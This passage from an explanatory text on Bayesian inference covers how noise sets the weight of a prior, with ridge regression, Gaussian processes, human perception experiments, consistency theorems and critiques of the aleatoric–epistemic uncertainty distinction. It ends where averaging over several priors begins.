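The same ratio of variances appears when the expected outcome depends on inputs. In linear regression, the outcome is β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ plus noise of variance σ². Give each coefficient an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance τ². Multiplying the logarithm of the posterior by −2σ² turns it, apart from a constant, into

Σ (yᵢ − fitted valueᵢ)² + (σ²/τ²) Σ βⱼ².

This is the quantity that ridge regression minimizes. Ridge regression is a standard way to stop a linear model from fitting noise, by adding a penalty on large coefficients to the squared error. The penalty's strength is σ²/τ², the number of observations that the prior was worth in the simpler model. Since the posterior is Gaussian, its peak is also its mean, and the ridge estimate is the posterior mean. (Software that averages the squared errors instead of adding them needs a penalty of σ²/(nτ²).)

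With one input and no intercept, the estimated slope is Σxy / (Σx² + σ²/τ²). The prior is now equivalent to σ²/τ² extra observations at x = 1 with an outcome of zero. Real observations count in proportion to x², so a point with x far from zero gives more information about the slope than one with x near zero.

With several inputs, the prior's weight in each direction depends on how much the data vary in that direction. Suppose the squared inputs add up to 100 along one direction and to 1 along a second, uncorrelated direction. If σ²/τ² is 1, the prior has 1% of the weight along the first direction and 50% along the second. If σ²/τ² is 100, it has 50% and 99%. The noise level at which the prior starts to matter therefore differs between coefficients in the same model.

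The ratio σ²/τ² determines the centre of a prediction but not its width. Multiplying both variances by 100 leaves every ridge prediction unchanged but makes its interval ten times as wide. Analysts often choose the penalty by cross-validation, testing several values on data held back from the fit. This can produce good predictions without determining how uncertain they are.

### Smoothing with a Gaussian process

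A Gaussian process extends the idea from coefficients to whole functions. It is a prior over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Usually the prior gives nearby inputs highly correlated values, so that an observation at one point carries information about its neighbours. If K is the matrix of prior covariances between the values at the observed inputs, and the prior mean is zero, the posterior mean at those inputs is

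K (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y,

where I is the identity matrix. For a single input this reduces to τ²/(τ² + σ²) times the reading, the weight that the rod's first reading received.

An example with two inputs shows how noise changes the shape of the curve. Suppose the function has a prior variance of 1 at both inputs and a prior correlation of 0.9 between them. If the readings are 1 and 1, both fitted values are 0.995 at an assumed noise variance of 0.01 and 0.655 at a noise variance of 1. If the readings are 1 and −1, the fitted values are 0.909 and −0.909 at the lower noise variance, but only 0.091 and −0.091 at the higher.

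A higher assumed noise level shrinks both the neighbours' common level and the difference between them toward the prior mean, but it shrinks the difference far more. The prior makes a shared level plausible and a sharp difference implausible, so when noise could easily have produced the difference, under the posterior most of it is noise. Over many inputs, this smooths the predicted curve, which passes close to every point when σ² is low but follows only the broad trend when σ² is high.

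### Noise that varies with the input

Many processes are noisier in some regions than in others. For example, a sensor may be accurate at short range but poor at long range. If the noise variance at each observed input is known, it replaces the constant σ² on the diagonal of the matrix above, and nothing else in the formula for the mean changes.

We call the two inputs from the last example A and B. Each has one reading, and we want to estimate the function at B. The estimate is a weighted average of the two readings and the prior mean.

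| Noise variance at A | Noise variance at B | Weight of the reading at A | Weight of the reading at B | Weight of the prior mean | Epistemic variance at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

When both readings are accurate, the estimate at B comes almost entirely from the reading at B. If only B is noisy, the estimate also uses the reading at A, and the reading at B gets only 5% of the weight. The prior matters more in this case, because its mean gets more weight and its correlation of 0.9 now determines how far the reading at A applies to B. A prior correlation of 0.5 would give a very different estimate from the same data. If both readings are noisy, neither is reliable, and the prior mean gets two thirds of the weight.

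A noisy region therefore has higher epistemic uncertainty than a quiet one with the same density of data, as well as higher aleatoric uncertainty. It will usually need more observations, or accurate observations nearby, to bring its epistemic uncertainty down to the same level.

### Priors that differ only under noise

If a prior is worth more observations when the noise is high, two reasonable priors should give similar answers on clean data and different ones on noisy data. Cui, Havulinna and colleagues (2020) show this with an experiment in *Informative Bayesian Neural Network Priors for Weak Signals*. They simulated datasets of 400 readings, each equal to a signal plus Gaussian noise. In each dataset, 20 of the signals had the same nonzero size and the other 380 were zero. They set the noise standard deviation to 1, 1.5 or 2, varied the signal size from 1 to 10, and generated 100 datasets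 for each combination.

They estimated the signals with four priors, all of which favoured solutions with few nonzero signals. Three were "spike-and-slab" priors, which give each signal some probability of being exactly zero and a broad distribution otherwise. The first fixed the probability of a nonzero signal at its correct value of 5%. The second gave that probability a distribution around 5%. The third, which Cui and colleagues proposed, was placed on the total number of nonzero signals instead, and made any total from 0 to 30 about equally likely. The fourth prior was the "horseshoe", which shrinks small signals strongly without setting them to zero.

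At a noise standard deviation of 1, the three spike-and-slab priors had indistinguishable errors, and the horseshoe also did well. At 2, the prior on the total number was significantly more accurate than the others, especially for signals above 6. The horseshoe was much worse than all three because it fitted the noise.

At a noise standard deviation of 1, almost no reading from a zero signal will be further than 5 from zero. At 2, about five of the 380 zero signals will give such a reading, and the reading alone can't distinguish them from real signals, so the prior has to. Under the prior with a fixed 5% probability, the model classifies each signal independently. A prior on the total links these decisions, so once the model has classified the clear signals as real, it needs stronger evidence to add more.

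Cui and colleagues also trained Bayesian neural networks, which have a prior over their weights, on seven public datasets. They used each dataset unchanged, then again after adding 100 irrelevant input variables and enough noise that at most 20% of the variance in the outcome was predictable. The table compares a vague prior with one that encoded rough knowledge of how many inputs matter and how much variance they explain. Scores are the proportion of variance explained on test data.

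| Dataset (approximate size) | Original, vague prior | Original, informed prior | Noisy, vague prior | Noisy, informed prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing (20,000) | 0.794 | 0.797 | 0.138 | 0.141 |
| Bike sharing (17,000) | 0.932 | 0.932 | 0.149 | 0.166 |
| Kin8nm (8,100) | 0.930 | 0.930 | 0.132 | 0.153 |
| Concrete strength (1,000) | 0.895 | 0.898 | 0.081 | 0.116 |
| Energy efficiency (700) | 0.960 | 0.961 | 0.148 | 0.157 |
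| Boston housing (500) | 0.788 | 0.804 | 0.052 | 0.101 |
| Yacht hydrodynamics (300) | 0.990 | 0.989 | 0.112 | 0.186 |

On the original data, the choice between these priors hardly matters, except perhaps for Boston. On the noisy versions, the informed prior nearly doubles the score for Boston and raises it by two thirds for Yacht, both small datasets, but barely raises it for California, the largest. This is weaker evidence about noise than the first experiment, because the noisy versions also had 100 extra inputs, and some of the benefit must come from the informed prior's limit on how many inputs were relevant.

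In the Gaussian model, before any data, the expected outcome accounts for τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the variance of a reading, which equals 1/(1 + k). Someone who believes the inputs explain 20% of the variance therefore treats the prior as worth four observations. In genetics, a single gene may explain 1% of the variance, which would make the prior worth 99 observations.

In a final test, Cui and colleagues used variants in each of six genes to predict the level of a substance in the blood, with data on 4,620 people. For LIPC, the gene with the strongest signal, the networks did well without an informed prior, and adding one improved them further. For APOA5, only the networks whose prior included both kinds of knowledge predicted better than guessing the average. The other methods overfitted badly.

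### Reaching with blurred feedback

Psychologists have tested whether people give more weight to prior knowledge when evidence is noisy, as the formula for w requires. In *Bayesian integration in sensorimotor learning* (Körding and Wolpert, 2004), ten people reached for a target in a virtual-reality set-up that hid their hand and showed a cursor instead. On each trial the computer shifted the cursor sideways by a random amount, with a mean of 1 cm and a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. Halfway through the reach, the cursor either appeared for a tenth of a second, as a sharp dot or a cloud of dots with a medium or large spread, or did not appear at all. Participants saw where they had ended up only on the trials with a sharp dot.

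The distribution of shifts is the prior in this task, and the flash is a single noisy reading. After 1,000 practice trials, participants who saw no flash pointed 0.97 cm to the left on average, which almost exactly cancelled the mean shift. When they saw a flash, they corrected for a mixture of the shift it showed and the mean shift, giving the mean more weight as the blur increased.

Körding and Wolpert compared this with two alternatives, neither of which fits the data. People who corrected only for what they saw would have hit the target on average at every level of blur, though with more scatter. People who had learned a fixed rule from the sharp trials would have applied the same correction at every level.

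Körding and Wolpert estimated that the flash had a noise standard deviation of 0.36 cm when sharp, 0.67 cm with medium blur and 0.8 cm with large blur. With n = 1 and τ = 0.5 cm, the prior gets weights of 34%, 64% and 72%. For a true shift of 2 cm, the average estimate would be 1.66, 1.36 and 1.28 cm. With large blur, the weighted estimate has a mean squared error of 0.18 cm², against 0.64 cm² for an estimate based on the flash alone.

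Körding and Wolpert derived these noise estimates by assuming that participants followed the formula, so the estimates can't test it. They had no separate measure of how well people could see the cursor, and they describe the match as qualitative. Participants made almost no average error when the true shift was 1 cm, where the prior and the evidence agree, which gives the formula some further support. Six other people learned a prior with two peaks 4 cm apart, and their responses implied a separation of 4.8 cm, with a standard error of 0.8 cm.

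### Too much weight on noisy evidence

When researchers control the noise directly, people usually adjust in the right direction but not far enough. In *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task* (Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues, 2020), participants guessed the position of a hidden octopus from eight dots scattered around it. One of the two octopuses moved around more than the other, and participants could learn from feedback how each one moved. Since the dots came from a known distribution, the optimal prior weight follows from the formula with n = 8. For the more mobile octopus, it is about 1% when the dots are tightly packed, 15% at a medium spread and 42% at a wide one.

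The 26 people in the first experiment were close to optimal with the tight dots, but at the medium and wide spreads they relied on the dots far more than they should have. They had learned the prior, because when no dots appeared, their guesses had almost the same mean and spread as the octopuses' true positions. Kiryakova and colleagues introduced the wide spread only in the fourth of five blocks, to see whether people would discount it at once or need to learn by trial and error. On average, participants gave it slightly less weight than the medium spread, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, 12 people heard beforehand that one octopus "moves quite a bit". They discounted the new dots, but not enough.

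Other studies with two priors and two noise levels report similarly mixed results. In *Temporal stability of Bayesian belief updating in perceptual decision-making*, people relied less on noisier evidence, but their median weights differed from the optimum in three of four conditions. In *Bayesian accounts of perceptual decisions in the nonclinical continuum of psychosis*, the median weights differed from the optimum in all four conditions, across two sets of participants.

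*Bayesian regression explains how human participants handle parameter uncertainty* (Jegminat, Jastrzębowska and colleagues, 2020) studied a task closer to statistical regression. Seven people saw four noisy dots from a parabola y = wx² (here w is the curvature, not the prior weight) and had to mark where the curve would be at x = 2. The curvature was close to either 1 or −1, with equal probability, so the right answer was near 4 or −4. The noise standard deviation was 0.03, 0.1 or 0.4. Participants saw each of 20 sets of dots 20 times at each noise level, so the researchers could compare the full distribution of answers with the posterior predictive distribution.

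All four dots were near the bottom of the curve, where a parabola is almost flat, so noise quickly hides which way it opens. If the dots' best-fitting curvature is exactly 1, the posterior probability that the curve opens upward is practically 100% at the lowest noise level, 96% at the middle one and 55% at the highest. Participants' answers changed accordingly, from one cluster at low noise to two at high noise. Rules that start by estimating a single best curvature can't produce two clusters. On average, full Bayesian regression predicted participants' answers at least as well as simpler rules at every noise level.

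Participants' answers became more spread out as noise rose, but more slowly than the Bayesian model predicted. Also contrary to the prediction, some sets of dots drew nearly the same answer every time, even at the highest noise level. Jegminat and colleagues suggest that people judged the noise afresh from each set of dots. Four noisy dots sometimes line up by chance, and someone who took this as a sign of low noise would trust them too much. A model that estimated noise this way matched the typical spread of answers better but predicted individual answers less well, so the explanation remains tentative.

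The other departure is in how people turned their beliefs into answers. To minimize squared error, they should have given the predictive mean each time, which is close to zero when the two directions are about equally likely. Instead, they seemed to draw an answer at random from the predictive distribution. This doubles the expected squared error, because the answer and the outcome then vary independently with the same variance. But the two clusters don't prove that people sample, since Jegminat and colleagues note that random errors in judging which way the curve opens could also produce them.

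People also rely too heavily on noisy evidence outside perception. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people change their beliefs too much in response to weak information and too little in response to strong information, both in experiments and in sports betting markets. They attribute this to people knowing which way to change their beliefs but not by how much. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* proposes that people start from a typical signal strength and adjust only partly for the case at hand. Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, attribute the problem more narrowly to people failing to allow for the noise that arises when they combine conflicting pieces of information.

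In an extreme version of partial adjustment, someone who treated every instrument as if σ were 1 would predict 1.818 in all three rows of the earlier table. That is slightly too low for the accurate instrument, where the correct prediction is 1.998, and ten times too high for the noisy one.

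## What a large dataset removes and what it leaves

With enough readings, a person can learn the rod's length to any accuracy, but it takes more readings with a noisier instrument. Starting from a prior variance of 1, the posterior variance reaches 0.01 when 1 + n/σ² = 100, which takes 99σ² readings. One reading is enough at σ = 0.1, but it takes 99 at σ = 1 and 9,900 at σ = 10.

With enough readings, the mutual information between θ and the next reading hardly depends on the noise level. In nats, it is ½ ln(1 + τ²/(σ² + nτ²)), which is close to 1/(2n) once n is well above σ²/τ², the number of readings the prior is worth. Noisier readings leave a larger posterior variance, about σ²/n, but the noise variance of the next reading, σ², is larger too, so the ratio of the two is about 1/n at every noise level. The table again uses τ = 1. After ten readings, the mutual information at σ = 10 was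 only about a tenth of its value at σ = 1, but after 1,000 it is just 9% lower.

| σ | Readings needed to cut the variance of θ from 1 to 0.01 | Variance of θ after 1,000 readings | Mutual information with the next reading, after 1,000 (nats) | Total over the first 1,000 readings (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.00050 | 5.76 |
| 1 | 99 | 0.001 | 0.00050 | 3.45 |
| 10 | 9,900 | 0.091 | 0.00045 | 1.20 |

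The last column gives the total mutual information between the n readings and θ. With k = σ²/τ², a reading that follows i others contributes ½ ln[(k + i + 1)/(k + i)]. Each numerator cancels the next denominator, so the sum over n readings is ½ ln(1 + nτ²/σ²). This sum is also the extra log loss that a forecaster can expect over the whole run from not having known θ at the start. At σ = 10 that loss is only 1.2 nats over 1,000 forecasts, because the outcomes are so noisy that knowing θ would have helped very little.

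### Guarantees beyond the Gaussian model

In 1949 Joseph Doob proved that posteriors concentrate on the true parameter value under weak conditions. The observations must be independent draws from one of the model's distributions, and different parameter values must give different distributions, a property called identifiability. Then, if the true value θ lies in a certain set with prior probability 1, the posterior probability of any neighbourhood of θ tends to 1 as the data accumulate.

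Miller (2018), in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, gives the full proof. It starts from the fact that a person's current estimate of any quantity that depends on θ equals the expected value of their estimate after the next observation. The successive estimates therefore form a martingale, and they converge to the estimate the person would make from an infinite record. An infinite record shows the long-run frequency of every kind of outcome, so it determines the distribution that produced it. By identifiability, that distribution determines θ. Most of the proof is devoted to showing that θ can be recovered as a measurable function of the record.

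The theorem's weakness is that its guarantee holds only with prior probability 1. A prior that puts all its probability on a single value satisfies the theorem, but the posterior is right only if that value is true. *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) objects that the theorem doesn't identify the parameter values at which concentration occurs, or limit the size of the set where it may fail. Miller accepts the first point but thinks critics make too much of the second. If the model has finitely many parameters and the prior density is positive everywhere, that set has zero volume. The theorem is less useful for models with infinitely many parameters, because the set can be very large even under a sensible-looking prior.

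The Bernstein–von Mises theorem describes the shape and width of the posterior when n is large. *On Bayesian Data Analysis* (2010) states it for independent draws from a regular model, with a prior density that is positive and continuous. The posterior is then close to a Gaussian centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, the parameter value that makes the data most probable. Its covariance is I⁻¹/n, where I is the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply one observation distinguishes neighbouring parameter values. For the rod I is 1/σ², and for a coin it is 1/(θ(1 − θ)). This limit does not depend on the prior. *Bayesian nonparametric statistics, St-Flour lecture notes* (2024) gives more general conditions: close to the true value the likelihood must behave like that of a Gaussian model, the Fisher information there must be positive, and a "testing condition" must also hold.

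The theorem gives no sample size at which the approximation becomes good. With σ = 10, τ = 1 and 100 readings, the approximate posterior variance of θ is 1, the same as the prior variance, while the exact posterior variance is 0.5.

The limit does give the general rate in nats. If two nearby parameter values differ by δ, the expected log loss from forecasting with one when the other is true is about ½ δᵀIδ. Averaging this over a posterior with covariance I⁻¹/n gives half the trace of I · I⁻¹/n, so for d parameters the mutual information with the next observation is about

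d/(2n).

The Fisher information cancels, so the formula doesn't depend on the noise level. For the Beta(1000, 1000) belief, which is based on 1,998 tosses, it gives 0.00025 nats, matching the earlier table. A regular model with 50 parameters would have about 0.025 nats of mutual information left after 1,000 observations. The formula holds only when there are far more observations than parameters, so it doesn't cover a neural network with more weights than data points. It also fails at the edge of the parameter range. For a two-headed coin and a uniform prior, the mutual information after n tosses is about 0.42/n instead of 0.5/n.

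### Data from the wrong place

Identifiability can fail in ordinary circumstances. Suppose the rod's instrument adds a fixed but unknown offset b to every reading, and the prior for b has mean zero and variance 4 mm², the same variance as the prior for the length θ. The person can now learn only the sum θ + b from the readings, so the variance of θ never falls below 2 mm², however many readings they take. This remaining uncertainty affects predictions for a second instrument that has no offset, but not predictions of the same instrument's next reading.

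Robin Young gives a starker example in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. The input is 0 or 1, and a hidden bit J is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Outcomes at input 0 are fair coin tosses whatever J is, while outcomes at input 1 always equal J. All the data come from input 0, and the task is to predict an outcome at input 1.

The data carry no information about J, so after a million observations the forecast is still 50–50, with an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. By the usual measure, all of this uncertainty is epistemic, because anyone who knew J would know the outcome. More data from input 0 will not reduce it, but a single observation at input 1 will remove it entirely.

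Young concludes that two common commitments contradict each other. One equates epistemic uncertainty with mutual information, and the other defines it as whatever more training data would remove. In this example the first makes the whole 0.693 nats epistemic and the second makes none of it epistemic. Young therefore proposes three classes:

- aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain even if J were known;
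- sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty, which more data from the same source would remove;
- mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty, which only data from a different source would remove.

The rod example with the offset has all three kinds of uncertainty. If the second instrument's noise variance is also 4 mm², the forecast for its reading has a variance of 8 mm² before any readings. Of this, 4 mm² is aleatoric and 4 mm² is epistemic. Unlimited readings from the first instrument would remove 2 mm² of the epistemic part, but removing the other 2 mm² requires data from another source.

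One reply is that "reducible" always meant reducible by some data, not necessarily by more of the same. Hüllermeier and Waegeman write that additional information can "in principle" reduce epistemic uncertainty, which is consistent with the hidden bit. Young anticipates this reply and answers that it makes reducibility depend on which data are allowed, which is the point of the three classes. Young adds that much practice relies on the narrower meaning. Some procedures respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data from the usual source, and researchers often validate a measure of epistemic uncertainty by showing that it falls as the dataset grows. The broader meaning does resolve the contradiction for the careful definition, so it is mainly a problem for these procedures.

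Calibration checks won't expose the problem. Over many cases, each with a fresh hidden bit, a 50–50 forecast at input 1 is right half the time, so it is well calibrated.

The floor is exact only if no data come from input 1, but something close to it persists when such data are rare. If outcomes at input 1 match J only 90% of the time, the starting mutual information falls to 0.368 nats. One observation at input 1 then reduces it to 0.146 nats, and ten reduce it to at most 0.006. But if only one observation in 10,000 comes from input 1, a dataset of 7,800 has a 46% chance of containing none, and the expected mutual information is still about 0.23 nats. Young proves that the number of observations needed grows in proportion to 1/η, where η is the share from input 1.

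More data can raise the mutual information between J and the outcome. In another of Young's examples, two hypotheses about a function agree between −3 and 3, where all the data lie, but disagree about how much it varies outside that range. The mutual information between the hypothesis and an outcome at 4 rose from 0.0115 nats with two observations to 0.0145 with 32. The data favoured neither hypothesis but sharpened both predictions, so they overlapped less.

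In this result, both the function itself and the choice between the hypotheses are unknown. If the parameters include everything that links one outcome to another, the expected mutual information between them and a future outcome can't rise as data arrive, because each new observation reduces it by the mutual information between that observation and the future outcome, which is never negative. Young's increase is therefore in one component of epistemic uncertainty as defined here, while the total falls or stays level.

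### Certainty about the wrong line

Doob's theorem also assumes that some parameter value reproduces the data-generating process. In a misspecified model no value does, but the posterior can still concentrate on the value whose predictions are closest to the process, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is the expected extra log loss from forecasting with the model instead of the true distribution.

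*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) shows that the maximum likelihood estimate converges to this closest value under standard regularity conditions. *A deterministic and computable Bernstein-von Mises theorem* (2019) stresses that the Gaussian limit for the posterior doesn't need a correct model either. Its conditions are that the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the limiting value, that the posterior concentrates there, and that the gradient of the log-likelihood has finite variance there.

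For example, suppose outcomes follow y = x² plus Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1, at inputs spread evenly from −1 to 1. The analyst knows the noise level but fits a straight line. With Gaussian noise of known variance, the closest line is the one with the smallest average squared distance from the curve, and here that is the flat line y = 1/3. At x = 1, the true expected outcome is 1. After 400 observations, the posterior for the line's height at x = 1 is centred near 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.01, so the true value is about 67 standard deviations away. After 40,000 observations, the centre is still near 0.33 but the standard deviation has shrunk to 0.001, so the true value is about 667 standard deviations away.

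In this example, the error at x = 1 appears in neither part of the reported uncertainty. If the analyst also estimated the noise level, the estimate would settle at about 0.31 instead of 0.1, because it would include the misfit from the curvature. The error would then appear in the aleatoric part, although a quadratic model would remove it. Haußmann and colleagues classify this kind of error as epistemic and note that only a larger model class or better assumptions can reduce it.

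A very flexible model would fix the problem with the straight line, but it can't use a variable that nobody recorded. Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that for flexible methods such as nearest neighbours and deep neural networks, uncertainty about the type of model "essentially disappears", leaving only the uncertainty due to limited data. Gruber and colleagues reject this as a general rule because it assumes that the data include every relevant variable, measured without error.

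An analyst also can't tell from the data how large the remaining error is. Gruber and colleagues discuss the Akaike information criterion, a standard score for comparing models, which estimates Kullback–Leibler divergence only up to an unknown constant that depends on the entropy of the true process. An analyst can therefore use the score to judge which of two wrong models is closer to the truth, but not how close it is.

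### Noise that another measurement would explain

Aleatoric uncertainty can also be reduced if "some data" can include measurements of a new variable. Let y = x + z + e, where x, z and e are independent, z has variance 3 and e has variance 1. If we record only x and y, the noise in predicting y from x has variance 4, however many observations we collect. Recording z as well lowers the noise variance to 1.

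This is the law of total variance again, applied to an unrecorded variable instead of an unknown parameter. In the form Gruber and colleagues use, the noise variance at a given x when z is not recorded is the average noise variance when z is recorded, plus the average squared error in the expected outcome from leaving z out. Here the two terms are 1 and 3, so the noise variance without z is 4.

An unrecorded variable can also distort the noise estimate without affecting the expected outcome. Suppose two annotators label equal shares of a dataset, one with an error variance of 1 and the other with 9. A model without the annotator's identity as an input will estimate a noise variance of 5. The resulting 95% Gaussian interval will contain almost all of the careful annotator's labels but only 86% of the careless one's. Gruber and colleagues point out that ordinary training wouldn't select the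 annotator's identity as an input even if it were recorded, because it doesn't improve the prediction of the mean.

Adding a variable gives the model more to learn. Hüllermeier and Waegeman write that extra features reduce aleatoric uncertainty and increase epistemic uncertainty. Whether epistemic uncertainty increases depends on how it is measured. In a linear regression with d unknown coefficients, independent inputs and plenty of data, the average epistemic variance of a prediction is about dσ²/n. Without z, there is one coefficient and a noise variance of 4, which gives 4/n. With z, there are two coefficients and a noise variance of 1, so the epistemic variance falls to 2/n. Measured in nats, however, the epistemic part doubles from 1/(2n) to 1/n. If z explained only 0.5 of the 4 units of variance, the epistemic variance would rise too, from 4/n to 7/n.

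Cases like this support Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's view that whether an uncertainty is aleatory or epistemic depends on the model. The 3 units of variance due to z are aleatory for an engineer whose model leaves z out and epistemic for one who plans to measure it. As ICLR Blogposts summarises their argument, an uncertainty is epistemic while the modeller is still prepared to gather information about it, becomes aleatory when they decide to stop, and becomes epistemic again if they think of something new to measure. The same post applies this to a chatbot that can ask its user a follow-up question. The user's first message may leave the right answer open, and whether that uncertainty is reducible depends on whether the chatbot will ask.

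A dice roll, for example, is random to someone who only counts the spots, but a sufficiently precise measurement of the throw would make it predictable. Some randomness may not depend on the model in this way. Haußmann and colleagues note that in standard quantum mechanics, no richer model would predict when a particular atom will decay. They call both kinds aleatoric uncertainty because they behave identically in the calculations, but warn against confusing them.

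### Seven quantities under two names

Bickford Smith and colleagues support their charge of incoherence by collecting the quantities that influential papers, especially those by Yarin Gal and co-authors, have called aleatoric or epistemic. These quantities are equal only in special cases, and the coin example shows how much they can differ. Suppose a forecaster regards every bias as equally likely, the coin lands heads nine times in ten, and someone later evaluates the forecasts on a fair coin.

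| Quantity | Label given to it | Value (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the forecast after unlimited tosses | Aleatoric | 0.325 |
| Expected entropy of a toss once the bias is known, under the present belief | Aleatoric | 0.500 |
| Entropy of the process that produces the training data (ten tosses) | Aleatoric | 3.25 |
| Entropy of the process that produces the evaluation data (one toss) | Aleatoric | 0.693 |
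| Fall in the forecast's entropy after unlimited tosses | Epistemic | 0.368 |
| Mutual information between the bias and the next toss | Epistemic | 0.193 |
| Entropy of the belief about the bias | Epistemic | 0 |

(The last value is a continuous entropy, which is zero for an even spread from 0 to 1 and becomes negative as the belief narrows.)

Instead, they propose to start from a decision and its loss. As with the two splits described earlier, the uncertainty of a forecast is the smallest loss that the forecaster can expect. The reducible part is then

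uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after unlimited new data,

where the expectation is over the data that the real process would produce. To calculate it, one has to specify a loss, a learning method and a data policy, meaning a rule for what data to collect. The method need not be Bayesian or have random parameters. Any procedure that turns data into forecasts will do.

Each of the puzzles above then has a definite answer. With log loss, the reducible uncertainty about Young's hidden bit is zero if the policy samples only input 0, and 0.693 nats if it includes input 1. The straight line with an estimated noise level has an irreducible variance of 0.099 if the inputs run from −1 to 1, but only 0.016 if they run from 0 to 1, where a line fits the curve better. Bickford Smith and colleagues note that the policy does not matter for a correct model with exact Bayesian updating, as long as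 the data densely cover the whole range of inputs. With any misspecification or error in updating, the policy matters again.

The reducible part can also be negative when someone starts out overconfident. Someone who wrongly believes that a fair coin lands heads nine times in ten has an uncertainty of 0.325 nats about the next toss. If enough tosses correct the belief, the uncertainty will rise to 0.693 nats, so the reducible part is −0.368 nats.

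This definition is precise but hard to use, because nobody has unlimited data and the true process is usually unknown. Bickford Smith and colleagues accept this, and recommend focusing less on the infinite-data limit and more on how much a realistic amount of new data is expected to reduce uncertainty.

### Mutual information as a forecast of what data will do

On this view, mutual information estimates the long-run reduction. If the posterior eventually concentrates on one parameter value, mutual information equals the reduction averaged over the forecaster's present belief about that value. The estimate is therefore correct on average for coins drawn from the forecaster's own distribution, but it can be far off for a particular coin.

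Bickford Smith and colleagues tested this on two models with exact posteriors, so that only a shortage of data could cause errors. One modelled a fair coin with a Beta prior. The other modelled draws from a Gaussian whose mean and variance, both 1, had to be inferred. With 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations and 50 random seeds, they compared mutual information with two targets. The first was the actual long-run fall in the forecast's entropy. The second was the fall in the parameters' entropy from one more observation, averaged over outcomes from the real process. Mutual information estimated the second target more accurately than the first, and both errors shrank as the data grew.

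Suppose we start with a uniform prior over a fair coin's probability of heads, and a single toss lands heads. The predictive probability of heads on the next toss is then 2/3, and the predictive distribution has an entropy of 0.637 nats.

| Quantity | Value (nats) |
|---|---|
| Mutual information between the bias and the next toss | 0.137 |
| Actual expected fall in the entropy of the belief from one more toss | 0.085 |
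| Actual fall in the forecast's entropy after unlimited tosses | −0.057 |

Mutual information overstates the short-run gain by about 60%, and for the long run it has the wrong sign.

Mutual information differs from the long-run reduction in both test models because their noise level is unknown. For the rod with a known σ², the entropy that remains once the length is known is the same for every length, so the forecast's entropy will eventually fall by exactly the mutual information, which is 0.203 nats after one reading. This isn't guaranteed for the coin, because its noise depends on its bias. The test therefore isn't evidence against mutual information in models that fix the noise level correctly.

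In active learning, an algorithm chooses which examples a person should label. Choosing them by mutual information, a method known as BALD, generally produces better models than choosing by total entropy. Yet in the experiments that Bickford Smith and colleagues examined, total entropy was the better estimate of the long-run reduction in uncertainty. They suggest that BALD works because these algorithms choose only one or a few examples at a time, so the short-run reduction is what matters. They don't claim that this holds in every setting.

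### What the distinction is still good for

Bickford Smith and colleagues want their framework to replace the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, but most critics don't go that far. A post in ICLR Blogposts advises researchers to keep the two terms as a rough guide and then state exactly which quantity they mean. Haußmann and colleagues keep the split but also separate statistical sources of uncertainty, which shrink as data accumulate, from systematic ones, which don't. They also distinguish uncertainty about a model's parameters from uncertainty about future outcomes.

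The rod's two variances add exactly, but the widths of the matching intervals don't, because width is proportional to the square root of the variance. The 95% half-widths are 3.9 mm for the noise and 2.8 mm for the length, while the full half-width is 4.8 mm. Gruber and colleagues show that aleatoric and epistemic widths don't add up to the width of a prediction interval even in linear regression, and ICLR Blogposts cites this as evidence against an exact split. This objection is weaker than it looks, because it concerns interval widths rather than variances.

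Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the source of the uncertainty may not matter to someone who has to decide immediately. It matters when they can wait, decline to answer or collect more data. Gruber and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Nguyen and colleagues in which labelling the examples with the highest epistemic uncertainty improved a classifier more than labelling random examples or those with the highest entropy. Labelling examples with high aleatoric uncertainty didn't help. So an imperfect estimate of the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can still help in choosing which examples to label, at least when the new labels come from a source that can resolve the uncertainty.

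Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen also defend the split on practical grounds, since engineers can use it to see which uncertainties they might reduce. They give more weight to the dependence that epistemic uncertainty creates between events, as it did between tosses of the same coin. Suppose y = x + z + e describes the load on each of 100 parts of a structure, and x is known. The variance of a single load is 4 whether z is drawn afresh for each part or is one unknown value shared by all the parts. But the variance of the average load is 0.04 if z varies independently from part to part and 3.01 if z is shared. An engineer who treated a shared z as independent noise would understate the standard deviation of the average load by a factor of almost nine.

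## Which of several priors governs the prediction at each noise level

A forecaster may be unsure which of several priors to use. For example, the rod might have come from either of two factories, each with its own range of lengths. Within each prior, noise still sets the prior weight, but it also determines how fast the data can shift the forecaster's belief from one prior to another.

### Averaging over priors

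Suppose the candidate priors M₁, M₂ and so on share the same likelihood, with a known noise level. The posterior predictive distribution is then a weighted average of the predictions under each prior:

p(y_new | data) = Σ P(Mⱼ | data) p(y_new | data, Mⱼ).

Each weight P(Mⱼ | data) is proportional to P(Mⱼ) × p(data | Mⱼ). The first factor is the forecaster's initial probability for that prior. The second is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data after averaging over the parameter values that the prior allows. With two candidates, it is easier to work with odds:

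posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor,

where the Bayes factor is the ratio of the two marginal likelihoods.

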